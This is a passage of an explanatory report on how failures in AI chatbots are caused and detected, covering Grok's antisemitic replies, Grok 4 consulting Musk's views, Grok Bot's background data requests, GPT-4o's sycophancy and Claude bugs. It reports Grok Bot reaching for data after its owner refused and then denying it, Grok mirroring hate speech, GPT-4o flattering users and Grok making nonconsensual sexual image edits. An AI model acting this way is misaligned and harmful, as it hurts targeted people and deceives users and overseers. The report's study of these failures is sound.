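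All these figures count from Monday night. The response to the weekend's answers was much slower. At least 39 hours passed between the press reports on the "Jewish executives" answer and the shutdown, and xAI acted within hours only once Grok's replies had become indefensible. Nothing suggests that the earlier answer would have led to a shutdown by itself. It was on topic, and it attributed the worst parts to "critics" and "theories". Mowshowitz thought a determined person could still defend it as a summary of other people's claims. Musk had also just told everyone to expect different answers, so xAI may not have considered this one a fault.

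### What the restored instructions told Grok

xAI described the old instructions that came back on Monday night as "deprecated", which means that its developers had retired them but not yet deleted them. The appended text called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves) and told it to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media. It had to mention any news or backstory related to a post. It was to avoid obvious remarks, and to leave out links and citations.

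The same text contained the three lines that xAI's staff blamed. Grok was to reflect the tone of a post, to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and to reply "just like a human", keeping things engaging and not repeating information already in the post.

The line about offending people was separate from the one xAI had added at the weekend. The weekend line was in the published prompt and permitted politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. The line about offending people, which came back on Monday night, was in text the public couldn't see and set no condition about evidence. In its technical account, xAI blamed only the hidden line, though it had deleted the weekend line on Tuesday.

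### How a hostile thread becomes a hostile reply

When a model is given a thread in which people sneer at Jewish surnames, one likely continuation is another sneer. Chatbots normally avoid this because their training and instructions keep them in the role of a polite assistant who is not part of the thread. The restored lines told Grok to reply like a human and reflect the tone, which meant answering as a participant, and a human participant in that thread would probably sound like the others. Grok also had permission to offend, which removed one of the more obvious reasons to hold back.

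The ban on repetition may have made things worse, although xAI doesn't explain why it listed that sentence among the causes. Suppose three people have already hinted that a surname explains someone's behaviour. A reply that agrees with them but isn't allowed to repeat them has to add something, and an easy way to do that is to state outright what they only hinted at.

Each reply then became part of the thread. Grok's first remark about Steinberg was only "every damn time". When users asked what that meant, the next input contained both the remark and the request to explain it, and Grok wrote that people with such surnames "keep popping up" in anti-white activism. The question about a historical figure then presupposed that there was a problem to deal with. A polite assistant would have rejected that premise, but Grok, reflecting the context, accepted it and named Hitler. Challenged again,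 it wrote "Yeah, I said it". Mowshowitz had described much the same spiral before xAI published its account. He argued that once a model has written something vile, it goes on to predict what someone who writes such things would say next.

xAI's description of the effect is similar. It says that the lines made Grok "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread, and give priority to earlier posts over refusing an unsavoury request.

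The range of the bad replies supports this. In May, Grok had brought up a single subject in threads about anything. In July, its offensive replies varied with the people it was answering, from rape fantasies to abuse of Polish politicians, as one would expect from an instruction about manner. Mowshowitz notes that when a Jewish user asked, Grok said it was against genocidal "solutions". It also kept criticising Donald Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service, which would be unlikely if it had simply started producing far-right propaganda.

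xAI should have been able to catch this before release. It says that it tests @grok's prompt and tools "against the distribution of personas on X", and a hostile thread is an obvious thing to include in such a test. Perhaps nobody ran the tests because the update changed only code, or perhaps the tests missed the problem. The members of Congress asked Musk whether the evaluations before release had shown any sign of antisemitism. After the incident xAI replayed the threads that had set Grok off, to check that the corrected system answered them properly.

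### Was the model really irrelevant?

The best evidence for xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is that the trouble was confined to the public Grok. xAI's account of this has some support from Mowshowitz, who had no reason to help the company and had already written that, by all reports, the private chat did not misbehave. If the two products shared bad weights, both should have misbehaved, but xAI didn't say which version each was running. Grok's boast about "maximum based output" also fits the claim rather well, because it resembles the phrase "maximally based" in the appended text, which the public didn't see until days later. This is only a hint, since "based" is a common word on X.

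The first problem with xAI's account is that the weekend's answers came before the update. Many reports attributed the whole affair to the "politically incorrect" line, which could explain why Grok was readier to repeat claims about Jewish executives, but not why it began praising Hitler on Tuesday. Mowshowitz was confident that the same sentence would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The appended instructions explain Tuesday's escalation, and the weekend changes explain the earlier slant, at least if the live prompt changed as early as Saturday.

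Wyatt Walls, who had exposed the February instruction, pointed out that xAI's weekend edit had also removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and web search results. This less famous change may have mattered more. Several users thought Grok was taking its information from far-right troll accounts. Without the warning, Grok would have been more likely to treat Steinberg as a real activist, and Monday's instructions would then have required it to adopt the tone of whoever was discussing her.

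The New York Times later tested how the system prompt alone affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder, Grok declined under the May prompt to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but blamed the left under the July prompt. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. The results show that a few sentences in the prompt can change Grok's politics, but not that they can make it praise Hitler, because the reporters asked survey questions and didn't replay hostile threads.

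Critics of xAI also pointed to offensive posts that nobody had asked for, but some of these examples are weaker than they sound. Engadget reports that Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code, "without prompting", but in a thread where it had already written "Heil Hitler" and joked about the Holocaust at a user's request. Mirroring would produce such a post. Engadget also lists the Hitler reply among posts that brought up Steinberg unprompted, but that reply appears to answer the leading question under Torba's post. Mowshowitz adds that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model read.

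The original Steinberg reply is harder to dismiss. According to Maginative (2025), the user had asked Grok to identify someone, and Grok added the remark about her surname without being asked. Grok could still have been mirroring its input if the screenshot or the retrieved posts were hostile, and the instruction to mention related news might have led it to bring up the floods. But in that case Grok was imitating material that its own software had fetched. That goes well beyond Musk's explanation of 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

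xAI's account doesn't explain why the old instructions hadn't caused such replies before. If they were deprecated, @grok had presumably run under them at some point, and the one about extreme scepticism was in the prompt that xAI published in May. Nobody seems to have reported Grok praising Hitler in those months, so the old lines probably had this effect only in combination with something new in July, perhaps the weekend's edits, new weights, or a larger number of people trying to provoke the bot. xAI's ablations show only that certain lines were necessary in that setting, since the bad replies stopped when its staff removed them. To find out whether the weights mattered, xAI would have had to run the same lines on an older version of the model, with and without the weekend's edits, and it reported no such test.

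Mowshowitz guessed that xAI had fine-tuned the model. Walls thought that Musk's posts also suggested this, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, blamed "the latest version of the Grok LLM" after brief testing. All three made these judgments before xAI explained itself, and the replies alone couldn't show whether the company had changed the prompt or the weights. Fine-tuning would explain why Grok gave in so easily, but not why the private chat stayed normal, unless the two products used different versions.

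Musk's statements don't help xAI's case much. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning an update that broke something that had worked. That agrees with the technical account. His remark of 12 July about "garbage" in the foundation model (the large model a company trains before adapting it to a product) fits that account much less well. He also complained that day that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a caricature of the left and "mechahitler". The next day he added that the internet has a great deal of left-wing nonsense, much less right-wing nonsense, and "not much in the middle".

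Musk was promoting his next model and offered no data, so his statement is hardly a diagnosis. Still, he owns the company, and he was saying that instructions couldn't make up for what training had put into the weights. His theory would explain why so small a change had such a large effect, since a prompt that pushes Grok away from one extreme might push it to the other. The New York Times results give the theory a little support, because Grok continued to lean left on abortion and discrimination regardless of the prompt. The theory can't explain the timing, because the change made at 11 PM on Monday was not to the training data.

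The two accounts are compatible if "independent of the underlying language model" means only that xAI hadn't changed the model that night. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered internet text and the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce some of it. On that reading, which fits the evidence best, deleting the appended lines ended the incident but didn't remove what the model had learned from that text.

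### The line that came back

xAI deleted the appended instructions, rewrote the surrounding code and promised to publish the new prompt. It also said that it had added monitoring and further checks before release. The "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt had a stranger history.

xAI removed that line from @grok's prompt on Tuesday 8 July. The next day it released Grok 4, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found the same permission in the new model's prompt. For some days, then, xAI had withdrawn the line from one product while it used it in another. On 11 July it gave Grok new instructions not to trust "secondary sources like the mainstream media" blindly. On 15 July, according to the New York Times analysis, it brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect claims.

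Reports from that week conflict over whether xAI had removed the permission from the published prompt. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it there after the fixes of 15 July, whereas BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says that xAI had apparently taken it out. Both may be right, because xAI kept separate prompt files for different products and edited them more than once. The two outlets could have looked at different files, or at the same file at different times.

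Restoring the line makes sense if xAI believed its own ablations, which had traced the replies to other sentences. The line's return is also weak evidence that the company was right. If the line had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, the replies should have come back with it, and The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis mentions no recurrence.

### Grok 4's surname

By then the first failure had caused another. On Sunday 13 July, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted that he had asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, for its surname, and it had replied only "Hitler" (Tech Edition, *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler*, 2025). TechIssuesToday (2025) quotes another user who wrote that people had repeatedly replicated the answer.

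This time the question was innocent, and the hostile material came from web coverage of what the @grok bot had written a few days earlier.

The answer was an extremely conspicuous fault, yet the earliest of these reports came about four days after the release of Grok 4. The obvious difference from 8 July is that Grok 4 Heavy answered paying subscribers in private, and few of them would think to ask a chatbot for its surname. If @grok had given the same answer, people would probably have seen it within minutes.

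xAI announced a fix on 15 July. Besides the warning about third-party sources, Willison found lines that told the model to trust its own knowledge of its identity and to avoid searching the web or X for such questions. xAI later appended the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get the old answer by telling Grok to search.

The patch keeps the model away from the articles but doesn't remove its habit of looking itself up. xAI seems to have recognized the limits of patching the prompt in a related case. The Decoder quotes a comment that xAI added when it used the prompt to tell Grok 4 not to derive its opinions from Musk's public statements, which said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

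## What outside records of Grok reveal, and how late

People found the May and July failures by looking at individual replies on X. Outsiders have found other faults in Grok by reading its published instructions, comparing large numbers of answers, watching its searches or logging its requests to other software. Some of these faults took a day to find and others took months.

### The published prompts

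xAI put Grok's system prompts on GitHub after the "white genocide" replies. GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file with the date of each change, so anyone can see which sentences xAI added or deleted, and in what order. This made the July edits easy to follow. By 9 July, NPR could date both the addition and the removal of the line about politically incorrect claims. Nobody outside xAI can date February's instruction about Musk and Trump in the same way.

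The public files also led people to blame the wrong line. NPR wrote that Grok's behaviour "appeared to stem from" the weekend edit, a sensible inference from what outsiders could see before xAI revealed the hidden instructions. Outsiders who can see only one of several inputs tend to blame a change in that input for whatever happens next.

A published prompt doesn't show most of the places where a fault can arise. It omits text that upstream code appends later, as happened in July, and the posts and search results that the software fetches for each question. It also contains no information about the weights, and xAI can change the model without changing the prompt. The dates are those of the public copies, which can lag behind the live bot.

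Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* in May 2025 that xAI's commitments to openness were only promises. The prompt files xAI published are still on GitHub, but it's unclear whether xAI was keeping them current in late 2026. Even a complete set wouldn't let outsiders confirm which prompt Grok was using, since only xAI can compare the files with what its servers send to the model. The security researchers who investigated another xAI product that November cited its documentation and list of updates, and don't seem to have had a published prompt to consult.

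### Comparing many answers

The files were more useful as material for experiments. In September 2025, The New York Times published a comparison of Grok's political answers under different prompts, which was possible only because the old prompts were public. If the reporters used the same model throughout, any consistent difference between the sets of answers came from the prompts.

The rightward shift by 11 July was mostly in answers about government and the economy. The Times also reported that on 10 July, Grok told a user on X that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" response and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

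Neither answer about Western civilisation looks like a malfunction. Many people worry about misinformation or birth rates, so a reader who saw only one answer would have had no reason to think that anyone had adjusted it. Musk's complaint revealed this change, but most of the other shifts had no such announcement. The Times published its comparison more than seven weeks after the last of the prompts that produced those shifts.

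Chance variation makes a shift like this even harder to notice. Suppose Grok blames the left for political violence in 30% of its answers under an old prompt and in 60% under a new one. That would be a very large change, yet a single answer that blames the left is only twice as likely under the new prompt. An investigator would need about 40 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a shift from 40% to 50%, the investigator would need nearly 400 from each. Ordinary users don't ask the same question 400 times, and most never see what Grok told anyone else.

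The Times test used Grok's programming interface, so it left out the threads, retrieved posts and surrounding code that shape a reply on X. It can show that changing a sentence in the prompt changes Grok's answers, but not how much Grok's replies on X changed on a given day in July.

Investigators can also keep the version of Grok fixed and vary the user. The campaign group Global Witness did this with invented personas, and The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reported the results on 18 December. When the persona seemed hostile to science, Grok supplied climate conspiracy theories and called people who attend UN climate talks "globalist parasites". ChatGPT's answers also varied with the persona. Users who received such replies would probably already agree with them, so the people best placed to recognise the fault were the least likely to encounter it. Nobody has established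 when the fault began, so how long it took to detect is unknown.

### Grok 4's visible searches

Users were much faster to notice that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions. xAI released the model on the evening of 9 July, and by the next day several X users were sharing examples, which Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher, helped to spread. Willison then reproduced the behaviour by asking Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied.

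Users could see Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions because it displays its searches while it works. They could not have learned where its opinion came from by reading only the one-word answer. If xAI had hidden the searches, an investigator would have had to collect Grok's opinions on many topics and compare them with Musk's, much as the Times compared prompts. Even then, any agreement could have had other explanations.

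The evidence that no instruction caused these searches is fairly good. Willison found no line about Musk in the system prompt. When he changed his question from whom Grok supported to whom "one" should support, Grok didn't look for Musk's posts, though a hidden rule to consult Musk on the Middle East should have applied to both questions. Willison guessed that Grok can identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searches for Musk's views when someone asks for its own opinion.

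xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. Willison couldn't rule out an instruction that Grok had failed to reveal, and July had just shown that such instructions could exist. But xAI had no obvious reason to invent this account, which was more embarrassing than a stray line of text would have been.

This is the closest thing in Grok's public history to a fault in the weights, and users found it in about a day. That counts against any claim that such faults always stay hidden for long. But this one was unusually easy to detect, because the model was new, many people were testing it for signs of Musk's influence, and it displayed a search query with his name in it.

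### A sample of a million posts

GrokSet, which Migliarini and colleagues built from public @grok exchanges between March and early October 2025, is large enough to show how well a collection of old replies can reveal faults that people missed at the time. They divided each day into six-hour windows and searched X for Grok's replies in each window, generally taking up to 300 conversations at a time. They then worked up the thread from each reply to find the posts that had led to it, and recovered every message in about 90% of the threads.

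GrokSet contains roughly 400,000 replies by Grok, judging by the share that the researchers' toxicity classifier flagged. That is a small part of the traffic. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand estimated in a working paper, covered by the online-deception publication Indicator, that users made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, between March and September. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 18 million. GrokSet therefore holds something like one reply in 45.

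Users in the sample mostly asked about contentious subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and national elections. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was most competent, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". If a bad instruction or a quirk of training had biased that answer, readers could not have told from the reply. Grok's posts also drew 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people in the same conversation, so other users were less likely to argue with a doubtful answer.

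Of the 366 replies the classifier flagged, it labelled 150 obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It found no threats and no "identity attacks". This is odd for a period that includes 8 July, because the "identity attacks" category ought to cover abuse of Jews.

Deletion explains part of this, and Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a conservative lower bound. They began each search from a reply by Grok, so a deleted reply would usually have kept its whole thread out of the sample, unless Grok had posted something else in the same conversation. To protect users' privacy, they released only the ID numbers of posts, not their text. Other researchers have to look the posts up on X, so new copies of the collection will lack any that X or a user has since deleted.

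But the sample would have contained few of July's worst replies even if nobody had deleted any. The researchers had roughly halved their sampling rate that month, to about 150 conversations per window. The faulty code was live for just over 16 hours, long enough for them to sample about 400 conversations. If a little under 1% of replies contained the antisemitic trope at the peak, the sample might have included three or four. The classifier could have missed those too, because it required a score of 0.9 out of 1 to label a reply an identity attack, and "every damn time" contains no slur or swear word. The multilingual version covered Spanish, Russian, French, Italian, Turkish and Portuguese, but not Polish, one of the languages in which Grok had insulted politicians.

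The May replies would have been even harder to detect with this method, because a polite paragraph about South African court rulings isn't toxic. A researcher who already knew what to look for could search the collection for "Kill the Boer" in threads about baseball. GrokSet is therefore better for studying behavior that lasted for months, such as Grok's tendency to copy a user's swearing, than for discovering a failure that lasted a day.

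### Image edits that everyone could see

Users also got @grok to alter photographs of women, without their consent, to show them in underwear or bikinis. 404 Media described the practice in May 2025. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents, says in its guide *Grok and @grok on X* that people had used the account to make sexually explicit deepfakes since the summer of 2025, including some of children.

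The practice grew enormously at the end of December 2025, after X added a button for editing pictures. By 2 January 2026, officials in France and India were demanding action. Common Sense Media reported that users were making nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" requests an hour in early January. X limited @grok's image functions to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

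The problem was easy to detect because the requests and the pictures were public, and the women could recognise themselves. The restrictions came eight months after the report in May and one to two weeks after the officials' demands. At the rate of early January, users made about 1.1 million requests a week.

xAI also didn't have to retrain anything before it could act. The restrictions changed who could use the feature and which requests the software would accept, so this was a prompt-level fault by the definition used for Grok's other failures. xAI had switched off @grok's text replies within hours of noticing praise of Hitler. It was much slower to restrict a popular feature that was doing what its users asked, and did so only after governments had threatened or opened investigations. The difficulty of repairing a fault sets a minimum repair time, but the actual time also depends on the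 developer's willingness to repair it.

### Requests that only a gateway logged

In November 2026, a finding about Grok Bot presented the opposite problem. Grok Bot is a set of AI agents (programs that use other software on a person's behalf) that runs on a platform made by the coding company Cursor. xAI launched it in beta on 11 August 2026. Owners can connect a bot to their email, calendar and work chat. The bot runs on remote servers, so it keeps working when they close their laptops.

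NewCore, a security company, published the original report, *Do You Know What Your Grok Bot Did Last Night?*, on 17 November. The company routes its employees' agents through a gateway that holds each request for data until the owner approves it by phone. According to NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), two bots made 31 requests over five days without being asked to do anything. Both first tried to read a calendar about four hours after setup. The gateway cancels requests not approved within three minutes, and none of the 31 reached any data.

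The second bot was a deliberate test. Its owner gave it real work, approved each access separately and turned down four offers to make tasks recurring. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* quotes the bot's reply, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins". The next morning the bot tried to access every application its owner had ever connected to it.

The bot had said only that it would not set up or suggest routines, so the background check-ins did not strictly contradict it. xAI's servers start these check-ins, and the owner could not switch them off from the chat. When NewCore's staff asked about the requests, the bot denied having made any. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* gives NewCore's probable explanation, that the check-ins were missing from the history the model could read. If so, the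 bot had no record of what it had done, and its denial was no more informative than Grok's explanations of itself in May 2025.

NewCore made the discovery with a gateway it sells, and its announcement recommends that other companies buy similar protection. SocialMag notes that the detailed evidence covers only two accounts and that nobody has publicly verified the logs. NewCore says it saw the same behaviour on several other accounts. The basic finding is credible despite NewCore's commercial interest, because xAI's support staff confirmed that the check-ins existed and that users couldn't turn them off. NewCore's description of the requests as "misalignment" is more doubtful.

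There is a good case that the bots were doing what xAI had designed them to do. In September, xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) advertised "work that starts without a prompt", and in November, xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) said that bots could recognise work that needed doing and offer to take it on. A bot can hardly recognise such work without reading something first. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) adds that a setup message tells owners that the bot keeps working while they are away and interacts with connected apps, and that the bot asks before changing anything in them.

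But the message soon scrolls off the screen, and owners don't have to agree to it. According to NewCore, the documentation mentions check-ins but doesn't explain that they read connected applications. An owner who had refused every recurring task could reasonably expect the bot to stay idle. The evidence so far suggests that xAI intended the check-ins but explained them badly, and that the fault lay more in the missing record and the missing switch than in anything the model had learned.

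NewCore reported the check-ins to xAI on 4 November. If they began with the beta, they had been running for up to 85 days by then, but xAI may have added them later. xAI's support staff confirmed the behaviour the next day, and on 12 November the company let administrators turn the check-ins off but left them on by default.

On an account behind the gateway, the first sign came about four hours after setup. On an ordinary account the same request would have succeeded, and the owner would not have learned of it from the chat history or a notification. Cybernews also reports a Grok Bot failure from October that was noticed without a gateway. A technology executive discovered that his bot had shared his banking information in a company Slack channel. He could discover this because the bot had posted the information where people could read it, and he would have found nothing if the bot had only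 read his account in the background.

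## Failures at other companies compared by cause and visibility

Grok's May and July failures were both in the prompt and easy to see, so either property could explain why people found them within hours. Failures at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, help to separate the two explanations because some were in the weights and easy to see, while others were outside the weights and hard to see. Both companies have published post-mortems, which are developers' own accounts of failures. The companies had obvious reasons to present themselves well, but the dates they give mostly agree with press reports.

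### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat (2025), the new version uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI found that it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward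 signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report testing it by training a version without the new reward.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of a small number of users who had the new version with that of everyone else, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have shown whether it was a problem. It released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

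The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged it partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would pass the test.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, so users noticed it without any warning. The company doesn't say when they first complained. It watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Detection therefore took about three days at most. It may have taken much less, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

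How easy the fault was to notice depended on the question. Anyone can see that praise for a terrible idea is wrong, but a little extra warmth in a reply to a sensible question could pass for politeness. Regular users could also compare ChatGPT's answers with those they remembered from earlier in the week.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The behaviour was much milder within hours of OpenAI recognising it, and gone in about two days.

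According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator offered a different explanation. He claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt that Sunday to suppress the flattery, so the two versions could differ even if the old prompt hadn't caused it. The old prompt may have contributed, but OpenAI had to replace the model to finish the repair, and its account of the training explains the behaviour well.

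Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune the day before the rollback that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He recognised a fault in the model's weights before OpenAI had explained anything. This is good evidence that the public can find a fault produced by training within days.

### Goblins

OpenAI took far longer to trace a much smaller oddity in its later models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1, although the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in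 the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often.

OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a user who previously saw one a year would now see fewer than three a year.

Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI analysed its traffic again and found that the creatures were concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

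OpenAI then found evidence that training had contributed to what had looked like an effect of the prompt. It compared answers that the model had written during training, with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the ones with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. As goblins became more common in training under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit had spread to the model's ordinary answers, although OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition. OpenAI thinks it then reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's answers as training examples.

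OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction against them.

Outsiders found that instruction before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post of 28 April by Ethan Mollick, who inferred from the line that GPT-5.5 would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Nik Pash of the Codex team confirmed on X that this was one reason for the ban, according to Futurism's *Creature Feature*. OpenAI published its account the next day, along with a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.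 The command shows that a prompt can suppress a habit that remains in the weights.

The detection time depends on what counts as identifying a fault. OpenAI measured the model's habit of mentioning goblins within weeks of releasing GPT-5.1, but took about four months to decide it was worth tracing. The habit did little harm, so nobody had much reason to hurry. A more harmful habit might have received more attention, but only if someone had thought to count the relevant word.

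### Three bugs on Claude's servers

Faults outside the weights can also go unrecognised for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes errors in the software that runs the company's models, rather than in the weights or the system prompt.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. These servers gave worse answers. At first the error affected only about 0.8% of the model's requests, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

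A hypothetical calculation shows why the early complaints didn't stand out. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers normally disappoint the user, but 30% do when the request is misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 5.2%, and misrouting 16% would raise it to 9%. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with a change that seemed so ordinary.

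The fault also affected users unevenly. Once the software had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-up questions there too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others saw none, and both groups described their experience accurately.

The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question, or write obvious syntax errors in code. Anyone could see that these answers were wrong, but Anthropic didn't roll back the change until 2 September, eight days later. Anthropic doesn't report when the first user complained. Only a small subset of users saw the stray characters, mostly in private conversations, so the fault didn't have @grok's public audience.

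The third bug was in the software that picks each next word from the probabilities Claude calculates. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that this software sometimes dropped the most probable word because different steps in the calculation used different numerical precision, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed an error in the shortcut the software used to find the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on such things as how many requests the chips were processing together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

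Anthropic rolled this change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. In its post-mortem, Anthropic dates the change to both 25 and 26 August. *Model output quality* (2025), its status page, gives 26 August, which is probably right, and puts the end of the problem on 5 September. These differences are too small to affect the comparison.

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation by late August, about three weeks after the first bug. It's impossible to know how many of the earliest reports were about the bug, since people complain about chatbots all the time. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, whereas anyone on X could read @grok's bad replies.

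### Lower quality in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had similar problems in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three unrelated changes, none of them to the model's weights.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because users had complained of long delays. It told users about the change in the program itself, and many soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone, and on 7 April the company restored the old default. The repair took about a month because Anthropic had made the change on purpose and thought it was an improvement.

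The second change introduced a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every turn after that, so the model kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problem because two unrelated experiments hid it in the versions they were using. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

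The third fault is the best comparison with Grok because it was in the system prompt. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

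Nobody could have seen that drop in a single answer. If the share of tasks solved fell from, say, 80% to 77%, a tester would need nearly 3,000 tasks per version to detect the change reliably. Anthropic found it within four days because it was already investigating complaints and had begun to test individual lines of the prompt. The company had also released a new model, Opus 4.7, on the day the drop began, so users who noticed a difference could easily have blamed the new model by mistake.

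Outside measurements didn't agree on how bad the decline was. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The Veracode figures show hardly any decline, and because they compare models, they are weak evidence about the three changes in Claude Code.

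Nolan adds that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected that the company was saving computing power, which it denied. Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the post-mortem showed two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not to blame. Users had noticed the problem well before anyone could tell them its cause.

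### Agents, and what users post about them

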